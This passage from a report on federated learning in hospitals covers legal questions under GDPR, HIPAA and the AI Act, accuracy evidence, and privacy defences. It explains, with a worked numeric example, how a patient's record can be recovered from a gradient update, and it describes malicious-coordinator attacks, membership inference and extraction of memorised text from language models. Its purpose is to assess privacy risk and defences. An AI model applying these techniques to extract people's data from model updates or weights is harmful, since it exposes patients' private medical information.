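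Bürgler argues that distributed training protects privacy while letting hospitals use their full data without anonymising them first. The model can then learn from the dates and notes that anonymisation would remove. The training must still meet the conditions of Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR.

### The argument under HIPAA

Companies that sell the technology make a similar case under HIPAA. Duality, for example, advertises training on real patient populations "without centralizing or exposing PHI".

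Hospital A is already allowed to use its own PHI to improve its own care. After training, it sends out only weights, which contain no names, dates or records. If the weights are not PHI, A has disclosed no PHI, and several of the problems with pooling disappear. C no longer has to limit itself to the 150 patients it shares with A. No contractor combines the hospitals' PHI, so nobody needs a data aggregation clause. A vendor could pay the hospitals for their weights without breaking the ban on selling PHI.

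The coordinator might not need a business associate agreement either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says these agreements cover work that requires disclosing and using PHI, and averaging weights arguably requires neither. But if the coordinator's engineers log in to A's server to fix the software and can see patient records, A has disclosed PHI to them and needs an agreement.

Distributed training doesn't change the purpose of the project. If the hospitals are doing research, each needs permission for research, even if no record leaves the building. In Sommers and colleagues' project, the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system and Boston Medical Center each kept their own records, but both institutions' review bodies still had to approve the study, and they did so with a waiver of consent. The vendor would also face the same problem as before with its commercial model.

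The case for distributed training is strongest for hospitals that want to improve their own care and have no patients in common. It also depends heavily on the assumption that model weights are not protected health information (PHI).

### What happens to accuracy

Two early projects showed that the method could work on a large scale. In 2021, 20 institutions trained EXAM, a model that predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. In 2022, 71 sites around the world trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans. Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* that the tumour model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part surgeons can target, and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. This shows the value of data from 71 sites but shows little about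 what was lost by not pooling them, because the comparison was with a smaller public dataset.

The better test is to train the same kind of model on the same data in three ways: at a single site, distributed across sites, and on pooled records. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies published up to March 2024, with 8,149 such comparisons. Distributed models had higher accuracy than single-site models in 83% of comparisons, while pooled models had higher accuracy than distributed ones in 78%.

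The distributed and pooled models were almost equal on another measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pooled models had the higher AUC in only 51% of comparisons. Averaging seems to preserve the ranking of patients better than the accuracy of each patient's estimated risk. A model that doubled every patient's estimated risk would still rank them correctly, but it would raise far too many alarms.

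The size of the gap matters more than how often the pooled model scores higher. When both models scored at least 0.80, which the reviewers treated as good enough for clinical use, the pooled model's typical advantage was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. But in up to 18% of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 0.80. In those comparisons, the typical gap in sensitivity, the share of true cases a model detects, was 16 points. A gap that size would mean about six more missed infections among the 40 infected patients in the three hospitals' test group.

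Newer studies disagree about whether distributed training is worth it. The table gives AUCs from two of them, *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* and the study by Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, who predicted whether intensive care patients could safely be given less ventilator support.

| Prediction | One site's data | Distributed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
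| HIV patients: death within a year | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| HIV patients: tuberculosis | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| Ventilator: 208 US hospitals | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Ventilator: Boston | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Ventilator: Augsburg | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Ventilator: Bern | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Ventilator: Amsterdam | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

For HIV patients, distributed training achieved most of the improvement that pooling would have. For ventilator patients, it did worse in all five databases than either pooling the records or having each hospital train alone.

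The method probably explains part of the difference. The best distributed HIV models used fine-tuning, in which each site trains the shared model a little further on its own patients. At Hospital C, this would move the diabetes weight from 0.48 back towards 0.90. The ventilator models were collections of decision trees, which a coordinator can't average, so it joined every site's trees into one large collection. The ventilator data were also very uneven, with Bern supplying 57% of the cases and the share of successful outcomes ranging from 18% in Bern to 46% in Boston. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues name both the joining method and the uneven data as likely causes of the gap.

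The results in *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, a paper on detecting the spread of pancreatic cancer, don't support its conclusion that its distributed method recovers much of the pooled model's performance. On the test patients from Berlin, the pooled model's balanced accuracy was 0.55 and the distributed model's was 0.42; guessing would score 0.5.

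### Small hospitals gain the most

Hospital size seems to explain much of the variation. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, compared local and distributed models at 21 Brazilian hospitals with a total of 17,022 patients. Distributed training raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a small neural network but barely raised it for logistic regression, the simple type of model in the infection example. The large, statistically significant gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

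Other studies fit this pattern. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centres did better with distributed training than alone, and the other, which had the best local model, did slightly worse. *Exploring the limits of localization*, which covers kidney injury at 23 hospitals, reports that five of them had too few cases to train a model without collaborating. Hospitals with plenty of data have less to gain. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), distributed training across three institutions performed close to pooling but did not consistently beat models that each institution had trained on all its own data.

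*Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* is the study most like the infection example. It covers complications after surgery at four centres. For kidney injury, distributed training raised the AUC from 0.760 to 0.786 at one centre and from 0.683 to 0.728 at another, but neither gain was statistically significant.

A shared model can also work better on patients elsewhere than a model a small hospital trains alone. Sommers and colleagues predicted which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would not get the recommended treatment. Boston Medical Center had only 261 patients in the project, against 4,887 at the VA. On Boston's own test patients, the local model had an AUC of 0.70 and the shared one 0.68, a difference well within chance. On VA patients, Boston's local model had an AUC of 0.64 and the shared model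 0.70.

The averaging formula gave Boston about 5% of the weight, so the shared model was nearly the same as the VA's model. When the researchers gave both sites equal weight, the AUC on Boston's patients rose from 0.68 to 0.70, which could again be chance. However, the predicted risks matched those patients' actual outcomes less closely.

Of the three hospitals, C therefore has the most to gain and A the least, yet the project depends on A's 120 infections. A might still join to find out whether its model has learned patterns specific to its own wards, but the others may have to offer more, such as covering its costs.

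### The work it takes

The training itself can be quick. Sommers and colleagues exchanged weights by hand through a private online repository. Each round took five commands, and two people finished all three rounds in about 30 minutes. Automated systems usually need dedicated servers, changes to hospital firewalls and a lot of help from IT staff.

Preparing the data takes longer with distributed training. Both sites had to record every variable in the same way, and some variables existed at only one of them. The VA did not collect patients' preferred language or require insurance, and Boston could not supply income or a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, so the researchers dropped all four. They thought social factors like these might explain why some patients miss out on treatment. Pooled data would have had the same gaps, but one analyst could have looked at both datasets when deciding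 how to handle them.

A common format still leaves gaps in the data. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues converted 39 variables from all five databases to a shared standard, but albumin, a routine blood measurement, was missing from 42% of the data in one database and 99% in another.

According to Diniz and colleagues, distributed models also need more computation than the alternatives, especially if the hospitals add protections such as secure aggregation or differential privacy. These protections rarely double the development time.

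### Few projects leave the laboratory

Most published "federated" studies never involved separate hospitals training together. Teo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, found that 5.2% of 612 studies were real-life applications. Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning in healthcare*, counted 25 real deployments among 772 papers, or 3.2%. The share was 8.8% of 68 studies in *Federated learning in cancer imaging* and 13% in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*. These reviews cover different fields and use different definitions, so the differences between their figures don't mean much, but real projects were uncommon in all four.

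Santos and Keane (2026) propose a scale from 0 to 5 to clarify the distinction in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*. At level 1, researchers split one dataset into pieces and treat each piece as a hospital. At level 2, the data come from several real hospitals but have already been pooled. Level 3 is the first at which separate institutions keep their own data and train across their actual networks. At level 5, the model learns continuously from live hospital systems with no human involvement. The ventilator study is at level 2 because it ran on one machine, and the myeloma project is at level 3.

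Even level 3 doesn't mean doctors use the model. Sommers and colleagues say theirs needs more work before it is ready for patients. So the share of projects that have changed patient care is probably lower than the reviews' figures.

The shortage of real projects also weakens the evidence on accuracy. Comparing distributed training with pooling requires pooled data, so most comparisons come from places where pooling was possible. Sommers and colleagues could not make the comparison because their data-use agreements did not allow the two sites to combine records. Pitsik and colleagues report that real deployments generally performed almost as well as pooled baselines, but they had only 25 to examine. They attribute the shortage more to infrastructure and organisation than to the algorithms. Santos and Keane likewise point to the limits of hospital IT and to formal agreements between institutions,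 which hospitals usually still need even when no records move.

Public infrastructure could help with both. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (Jacquemin, 2026) reports that the European Health Data Space is testing a federated model for patient care and for secondary uses such as research.

### The AI Act and data that nobody can see

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems, both encourages distributed training and makes it harder. Recital 69 mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data as a way to protect privacy. But Bürgler points out that the Act classes most medical uses as high-risk, and that its requirements for those systems are based on the assumption that the developer can examine the training data.

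Article 10 requires developers to check their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. If Hospital A is responsible for the infection model, it has to meet these requirements for 4,000 records at B and C that it has never seen. The GDPR specialists whom Lieftink and colleagues interviewed worried similarly about accuracy, because the people running the training can't check the records and have to rely on whoever supplies them.

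The hospitals can make some checks indirectly. The EDPS and AEPD suggest that the coordinator ask each site for summary statistics, or test whether adding a site's update makes the shared model better or worse. If the model gets worse whenever C's weights are added, C's data may be faulty, or C's patients may differ from the other hospitals' patients. If the patients differ, excluding them would create the kind of bias that Article 10 is meant to prevent.

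Bürgler describes two more ambitious methods. One computes the model's error rates for different groups of patients across all the hospitals, using encryption and added noise so that no individual's result is visible. The other, agnostic federated learning, trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group instead of on average. Suppose the ordinary model makes errors on 10% of patients at A and B and 40% at C, for an average of 13%. The alternative might halve C's error rate to 20% while raising the rate at A and B to 14% and the average to 14.6%. This method keeps C's patients from being neglected in training, but it does not correct errors or gaps in C's records.

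Researchers rarely report checks of this kind. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reviewed 22 studies, none of which explicitly reported a formal analysis of fairness or of results for subgroups of patients.

Articles 15 and 17 add duties on accuracy, robustness and quality management, which call for close monitoring during training. The coordinator can test the model after every round, but the hospitals' computers sit idle during each test, and Bürgler cites an estimate that this idle time accounts for about 31% of total power use. Testing every few rounds saves energy but may miss the point when the model starts to memorise its training data. If encryption prevents the coordinator from testing the model, the hospitals have to do it, and the developer remains responsible for the result.

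A sensible agreement between A, B and C would therefore require each hospital to run the same checks on its own records and report the results. Bürgler thinks it is unclear whether the techniques for handling differences between hospitals are enough to satisfy Article 10. Bürgler calls for a flexible reading of the Act or, failing that, separate rules for federated learning.

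## The case that distributed training still handles personal data

Critics of distributed training accept that the records stay in the hospitals, but argue that training a model on them is already a use of patient data, and that the updates a hospital sends out can reveal some of that data. If the first objection is right, each hospital needs legal permission before training starts, and if the second is also right, the hospitals need permission to exchange updates as well.

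### Local training needs its own permission

The first objection is easy to establish under the GDPR, because "processing" covers any use of personal data. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani conclude in *Federated networks and secondary uses of health data* (2025) that an analysis run inside a hospital counts as processing even if the person who ordered it never sees a record. The EDPS and AEPD likewise say in their *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) that local training needs a valid legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and security. Hospital A therefore needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception to train on its 6,000 records, just as it would to pool them.

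Outside researchers may need a legal basis of their own. A researcher who sends a model to three hospitals decides why the records are processed and, through the code, how. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani say this makes the researcher a controller, and warn that a single consent from the patient may not cover everyone involved. Browsing a catalogue of the variables each hospital holds is not processing, since it doesn't use any patient's data.

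HIPAA leads to a similar result, because training on PHI is a use that needs a permission even if no record leaves the hospital.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, considered both objections when it advised two health care providers in autumn 2022. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. According to IMY's *English Summary* of the pilot, local training appeared to have a legal basis, because IMY reads the purposes in Swedish health care law as allowing for new technology.

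Exchanging what the two models had learned was a bigger problem. IMY thought that either provider could obtain personal data from the other through deliberate attacks, although this would be cumbersome, and concluded that the exchange would disclose personal data. Both providers are public authorities, and patient data in Swedish health care are generally secret, but IMY did not assess whether any exception applied.

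The project used no real personal data, according to the slides in *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), so IMY was judging what an attacker could do in principle. IMY also cautioned that other forms of federated learning might lead to a different conclusion. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the providers still did not extend the project, but that the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to the technique, provided that its risks are properly assessed.

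### Who is responsible for the training

Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani doubt that a hospital will always be the only controller of its records, even if nobody else can see them, because EU case law doesn't require a controller to hold the data or have access to them. Common rules on preparing the data make joint control more likely, and distributed training depends on such rules.

The agreement between joint controllers matters more when no central organisation holds the data, because each hospital may assume that another is dealing with a problem. If a partner extracts a patient's details from Hospital B's update, the controllers should already have agreed who will inform the regulator and the patient.

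In the United States, the main question is whether the coordinator is a business associate. BCLP's *The HIPAA Trap Part 2* lists data analysis among a business associate's functions, and averaging updates is a kind of data analysis, so the answer depends on whether the updates are PHI.

Whether an update counts as PHI depends partly on what the hospital put into the model. If the coordinator could work out from hospital C's update that a patient had surgery on 2 February 2026, C would arguably have disclosed PHI, because an exact date is one of the identifiers on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list. If C had trained only on age, diabetes and blood results, a recovered record might contain nothing on the list. Removing identifiers before training is therefore a useful precaution, but it loses some of the detail that distributed training was supposed to preserve. The hospitals could also sign business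 associate agreements with the coordinator in case the updates are PHI. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) notes that AI projects involving PHI often need these agreements anyway.

### How an update can reveal a record

The second objection is technical. The division that recovered Maria Keller's age from the tiny model's update works for any linear layer trained on a single record. Such a layer adds up weighted values as the tiny model did, and its starting number, b, is called the bias. For a record with three values, the total is:

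z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let g be the rate at which the model's error changes as z changes. Raising the bias by a tiny amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is g. Raising w₁ by that amount raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is g × x₁. Likewise, the gradient for each of the other weights is g times its input. The three weight gradients are therefore the values in the patient's record, each multiplied by g, and the bias gradient gives g.

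Suppose Hospital C trains on one patient, who is 84 (3.4 decades over 50) and has diabetes and a white blood cell count of 12.5. The model predicted a 40% risk of infection, and she got one. In this type of model, g is the prediction minus the outcome, so it is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.

| | Age | Diabetes | White cell count | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her record | 3.4 | 1 | 12.5 | |
| Gradient that C sends | −2.04 | −0.6 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
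| Gradient divided by −0.6 | 3.4 | 1 | 12.5 | |

The coordinator recovers the patient's record exactly. The coordinator can also tell from the minus sign that the patient had an infection, because g is negative only when the prediction was lower than the outcome.

Larger batches make this harder. Suppose C averages her gradient with that of a 61-year-old man without diabetes who has a white cell count of 7. The model gave him a 20% risk and he stayed well, so his g is 0.2. The averages are −0.91, −0.3 and −3.05 for the weights and −0.2 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average now gives an age of 95, a diabetes value of 1.5 and a white cell count of 15.25, which matches neither patient. Four numbers are not enough to separate two patients, but a large network's gradient contains millions, and some parts of the network may respond to only one patient in the batch.

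Running several local training steps between exchanges also makes training data harder to recover. The coordinator receives the total change but not the weights in between, which hides how much each batch contributed. Researchers have still recovered data from such updates in some experiments.

Simple division often doesn't work on deeper networks, because their first layers mix neighbouring parts of an image. An attacker can instead start with random noise, calculate the update that this fake image would produce, and keep changing the image until its update matches the real update. The search can fail if the update doesn't clearly identify the original image. Higher-resolution images are also harder to recover. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), doubling the resolution weakened the attack more than doubling the batch size did.

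### What attackers have recovered

The success of an attempt to recover patient data from model updates depends heavily on whether the coordinator follows the agreed procedure. An "honest-but-curious" coordinator follows it but studies the updates it receives. A malicious one changes the model before sending it out so that the updates reveal more.

In experiments, malicious coordinators have recovered much of the training data. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026) simulated six institutions training a small language model on radiology reports and discharge summaries. The coordinator added a layer that sorted pieces of text into 1,000 bins. If a bin caught only one piece, the coordinator could recover it with the division above. It reconstructed between 27% and 75% of the 32-token sequences exactly (a token is a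 word or part of a word). For discharge summaries, the rate was 65–70% with batches of 64 sequences and 27–29% with batches of 256.

This was a worst case, with no protection. The text came from public datasets with identifiers already removed, so the attack recovered clinical details but not names. The extra layer made the model about 1.4% larger. A hospital could notice this if it checked the model's size, but Parampottupadam and colleagues say current systems don't require such a check. Numerical records are vulnerable to malicious coordinators too. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) reports perfect recovery of batches of up to 4,096 records from image and tabular datasets.

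The evidence on honest-but-curious coordinators is more mixed. Valadi and colleagues used the matching method to attack modern image networks, with one image per batch and the correct label known. They recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of the five networks they tested on full-size photographs. They conclude that this method is unlikely to recover images from modern systems.

A year later, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a network that nobody had tampered with. They calculated the images directly from the gradients instead of searching for a match. Valadi and colleagues had left direct methods out of their tests because such methods typically needed a malicious coordinator. This attack did not need one, so their reassurance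 applies only to attacks that search for a match. But the newer attack used a gradient from a single training step, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a hospital that trains for many steps before sending an update.

Attacks on medical imaging models have mostly recovered blurry images. An attack in *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models* extracted coarse structures and some features from a standard network. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, attacked a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Even with one image per batch, they recovered only the rough shape of the head.

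With the same model, it was much easier to find out who was in the training data. Raggio and colleagues calculated the gradient for a given scan and checked whether it pointed in a similar direction to a hospital's update. The attack distinguished scans the hospital had trained on from other scans with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The attacker needed a copy of the patient's scans, so the attack would reveal nothing new about her brain, but it could reveal that she had been a patient at that hospital and was part of the study.

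These results justify treating a single-step gradient from a small batch as if it contained the patients' records. An update that C sends after many passes through 1,000 records is much safer, though none of these studies shows that it is anonymous. The EDPS and AEPD similarly say "it should not be assumed" that updates or the resulting models "can be treated as anonymous data", but also that reconstruction may be impossible in most cases. The controller has to assess the risk for each system at the outset. Jacquemin (2025) adds that combining results may not be enough for rare diseases, because it relies on hiding each patient among many others.

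### Secure aggregation

Supporters reply that the coordinator needs only the total of the individual updates. Secure aggregation gives it only that total.

Suppose hospital A's update would raise the diabetes weight by 0.10 and hospital B's would lower it by 0.04. The two hospitals secretly agree on a random number, say 7.31. A adds it to its update and sends 7.41, while B subtracts it and sends −7.35. The coordinator can't work out either hospital's update from these numbers, but when it adds them, the random numbers cancel and leave the correct total, 0.06. With more hospitals, every pair agrees on its own random number. If larger hospitals should count for more, each hospital first multiplies its update by its number of patients.

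When Raggio and colleagues added secure aggregation, the AUC of their membership attack fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, with almost no effect on the quality of the synthetic scans. They describe these values as near random, which is fair for three of the four centres. The fourth centre's AUC of 0.23 is further from random, because an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77. That centre had only 15 patients, so this may be chance.

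With only two participants, secure aggregation hides their updates from the coordinator but not from each other. In the two-hospital example, A knows that its own update was 0.10, so it can subtract this from the total of 0.06 to get B's update. Secure aggregation would therefore not have solved the Swedish project's problem, because IMY was worried about what the two providers could learn about each other. With three hospitals, A can work out only the sum of B's and C's updates, although A and B could work together to expose C's.

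Hiding the updates also makes it harder to catch bad ones. In another of Raggio and colleagues' experiments, one centre trained on pure noise, which raised the average error at another centre from 87 to 765 units. Using the median of the updates instead of the average reduced the error to 85. But the coordinator needs the individual updates to find a median, and ordinary secure aggregation gives it only their sum. The hospitals may have to choose between protecting patients from the coordinator and protecting the model from a faulty or dishonest partner.

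Encryption can do the same job as the random numbers. In homomorphic encryption, the hospitals encrypt their updates, the coordinator adds them up without being able to read them, and the hospitals decrypt the result. Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, found that this did not reduce accuracy. With encryption, training a small neural network took about 17 hours and 40 minutes instead of 10 and a half hours, but a simpler model took no longer to train.

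### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation still leaves the total and the finished model, and someone may be able to learn about a patient from those. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn. A training procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every possible set of results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. Suppose D contains Maria Keller's record and D′ doesn't. The formula means that adding her record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely, and because D and D′ can swap places, removing it can't either. Many systems use a looser version that adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

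Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria's record is in the data. Seeing the result can raise this to at most about 52% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.995% if ε is 10, which is hardly any protection.

Random noise provides the guarantee. If a hospital publishes its number of infections, one patient can change the count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the hospital adds noise with a typical size of 1. With ε = 0.1 the typical size is 10. Noise of 10 would change Hospital A's count of 120 by about 8%, but it could halve Hospital C's count of 20. During training, the system similarly limits the size of each update and then adds noise in proportion to the limit. If each hospital adds its own noise, it distorts the contributions of small hospitals most, and these hospitals have the most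 to gain from joining.

Sharma and colleagues measured the trade-off by using the records of 660,427 people in four Swedish counties to predict who would have heart failure or a heart attack within four years.

| Training method | Neural network: AUC | Neural network: sensitivity | Logistic regression: AUC | Logistic regression: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.672 | 16.6% | 0.670 | 20.5% |
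| Distributed | 0.680 | 18.4% | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Distributed, encrypted | 0.686 | 19.0% | 0.664 | 20.5% |
| Distributed, differentially private | 0.657 | 7.9% | 0.623 | 1.8% |

None of these models was very good, partly because they used only ten pieces of information about each person. But with differential privacy, the neural network found fewer than half as many cases while raising about as many false alarms. The logistic regression model almost stopped raising alarms, so the hospitals could recover some of its lost sensitivity by lowering the alarm threshold.

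The privacy these models gained in return was weak. The neural network used ε = 1, but the system added noise in each of 250 rounds. If ε = 1 applies to each round, as the procedure suggests, simply adding up the rounds gives a total of 250. The logistic regression model used ε = 10,000, which guarantees nothing in practice. Other settings or better accounting might give a better trade-off, but this experiment doesn't show that a hospital can have both strong differential privacy and a useful model.

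Sharma and colleagues preferred encryption for their task. *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, a response to IMY's report on the Swedish pilot, tested both methods and also found encryption promising. Raggio and colleagues did not try differential privacy, because small errors in a synthetic scan can affect the dose calculation in radiotherapy. But encryption hides updates only until the hospitals decrypt the total, and it does not limit what the total or the finished model reveals.

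### Do both protections together satisfy the GDPR?

In *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research*, Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues (2023) review 56 publications and find two opposing views on model updates. Some writers consider the updates anonymous because the coordinator never sees the training data, while others consider them personal data unless the hospitals add protection. The review concludes that distributed training needs both differential privacy and secure multiparty computation (the family of methods that includes secure aggregation) to meet the GDPR's requirements, and that this combination is secure enough to do so.

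The review's evidence for such a firm conclusion is thin. Only six of the 56 publications connected the legal and technical questions, and Brauneck and colleagues did not assess the quality of any of them. They knew of no court decisions on the subject and described their findings as theoretical. Some of the publications also disagree with the conclusion, arguing that even the combined protections can't guarantee privacy.

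Going through the GDPR's duties one at a time gives a more mixed picture.

| Duty | What the two protections change |
|---|---|
| Security (Articles 5 and 32) | They reduce what a coordinator or thief can learn from updates, but the hospitals must still protect the records |
| Data protection by design (Article 25) | They are good evidence that the hospitals have complied |
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | They limit what leaves a hospital, but not how much of each record it uses |
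| Transfers outside the EU (Chapter V) | They remove the problem only if what crosses the border is anonymous |
| Legal basis and exception (Articles 6 and 9) | They help a hospital that relies on legitimate interest, but it still needs a basis and an exception for local training |
| Informing patients (Articles 13 and 14) | Nothing |
| Agreement between joint controllers (Article 26) | Nothing |
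| Impact assessment (Article 35) | The hospitals can list them as safeguards, but still have to do the assessment |

The coordinator's position may not change much either. If it works on the hospitals' behalf, it should judge the data from their perspective under the EDPB's draft guidance, and the hospitals can read their own updates. An encrypted update that contains personal data would therefore be personal data for the coordinator too, and the coordinator would need a processor's contract. HHS similarly treats a cloud company that stores encrypted PHI as a business associate under HIPAA, even if the company has no key. The hospitals would still need a HIPAA permission for local training and would have to limit the PHI they use.

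The combination is therefore not sufficient, and it is probably not always necessary either. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and doesn't name either technique. Hospitals that meet its conditions for pooling coded records could lawfully share the records themselves, so it would be odd if they could never share unprotected updates, which reveal less. The case for requiring both techniques is much stronger if the hospitals have no permission to disclose patient data to each other and their project depends on the updates being anonymous.

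For A, B and C, secure aggregation is easy to justify because it adds little overhead and hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. Differential privacy is harder to justify because its noise could wipe out most of what C's 20 infections add to the model. If the hospitals leave out differential privacy, they should have a legal basis for sharing personal data with each other and should test the updates against known attacks before the first real round.

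## Whether trained weights are personal data

When training ends, hospitals A, B and C have a file of weights, whether they pooled their records or trained separately. The GDPR applies to the file itself only if the weights are personal data, in which case a hospital needs a legal basis to keep it, send it to a partner or sell it. Some academics argue that weights can be personal data. Hamburg's regulator argues that a language model's weights are not, and the EDPB says it depends on the model and on who has access to it.

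### What attacks imply about the law

Veale and colleagues based their 2018 argument on two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker who already knows some facts about a patient uses the model to recover others from the training data. Researchers had used patients' demographic details and a model for setting anticoagulant doses to work out some of the patients' genetic markers. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a patient's record was in the training data. Other researchers had done this with a model of hospital discharges.

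The legal argument is that a vulnerable model holds information about identifiable people, because someone who also has a list of patients can use the model to learn new facts about the people on the list. This applies even if different organisations hold the model and the list, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, that the information needed to identify somebody can be spread across several organisations. A company that has only the model may therefore hold personal data. *EDPS v SRB* confirmed that this depends on whether the company could realistically get the list.

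Membership inference reveals only whether a person's record was in the training data. Veale and colleagues argue that even this can be personal data, citing *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam answers in which the court said that personal data can include any kind of information about a person, however mundane. In a hospital, membership can also reveal medical history, since Maria Keller's record would be in the infection model's training data only if she had had the operation.

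Veale and colleagues acknowledge that some critics saw no privacy breach in the drug-dose attack. If patients with a certain gene usually need a low dose, anyone who knows this can guess that a patient on a low dose has the gene, even if that patient was not in the training data. Doctors routinely make such guesses. Veale and colleagues' definition of inversion avoids this objection because it requires the recovered facts to be more accurate for people in the training data than for other people. Each model has to be tested for this difference. They also thought it arbitrary that people's rights over a model should depend on whether it has a security flaw.

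### Information in another format

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, make a broader argument about models that produce text:

1. The GDPR applies to information in any format. A JPEG photograph of a patient is personal data even though nobody could recognise her by reading the file's bytes.
2. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. Published estimates range from 0.1% to 10% of it, word for word.
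3. If somebody can get personal data out of a model by means reasonably likely to be used, the model contains those data.
4. Such a model is therefore personal data, and anyone who stores, uploads or downloads it is processing personal data.

To show that models store facts about people, Nolte and colleagues experimented on GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. It completed the sentence "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They then edited the weights so that the model completed it with "Macron", but it still produced "Trump" when they asked about the president in different words.

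The experiment is good evidence that weights can hold a fact about a named person and that the fact can be hard to remove, but it is weaker evidence about patients. Nolte and colleagues chose a president to avoid exposing anyone less well known, and they say that their argument works for any personal data. But they also note that models are more likely to memorise text that appears often. A great many web pages name the president, while a patient's discharge summary may appear in the training data only once.

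### The Hamburg regulator's argument

Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) had taken the opposite view a year earlier in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which starts from how these models process text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words and longer than single letters. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns how likely each token is to follow others in a given context. After "Mü", for example, "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would make the German word "Mühe" (effort). The full name is not stored anywhere in the model.

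The legal argument builds on this description:

1. In the cases where the Court of Justice found personal data, the information pointed to a particular person. Examples are an internet address, an exam answer and a vehicle identification number.
2. A token such as "ller" points to nobody, and the likelihood that it follows "Mü" is a fact about the German language.
3. Nothing in the model therefore "relates" to a person, as the GDPR's definition requires.
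4. If nothing relates to a person, it doesn't matter what means anyone has of identifying people.

The claim about language is the weak point. It is convincing for one pair of tokens, but a language model predicts each token from a much longer context. Suppose a model trained on hospital notes is given "Mia Müller, born 3 May 1951, came back on day 12 with a wound" and assigns the next word, "infection", a probability of 99%. Each token is still a meaningless fragment, but the probability now depends on one woman's medical history. If being made of meaningless fragments ruled out personal data, an ordinary text file couldn't contain any either, because a single letter doesn't identify anybody.

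Hamburg also cites Denmark's regulator, which had compared a model to a statistical report. Such a report is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and totals. Nolte and colleagues reply that nobody can type a person's name into a statistical report and get an answer about that person. They add that such an answer can be personal data even if it is partly wrong.

#### Why Hamburg discounts extraction

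Hamburg accepts that researchers have made language models repeat training text, including information about people, but doubts that this makes the models personal data. A model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. An attacker also needs expertise and time, and to be sure the output is real, has to compare it with the original training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Hamburg adds that bypassing a developer's protections might be a crime in Germany. It concludes that extraction may take disproportionate effort or be illegal, in which case it would not count as a means reasonably likely to be used.

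One research team put the cost of an extraction attack at only $200. Hamburg's data protection authority replies that the figure covered 25 million queries but not the team's expertise and time, or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

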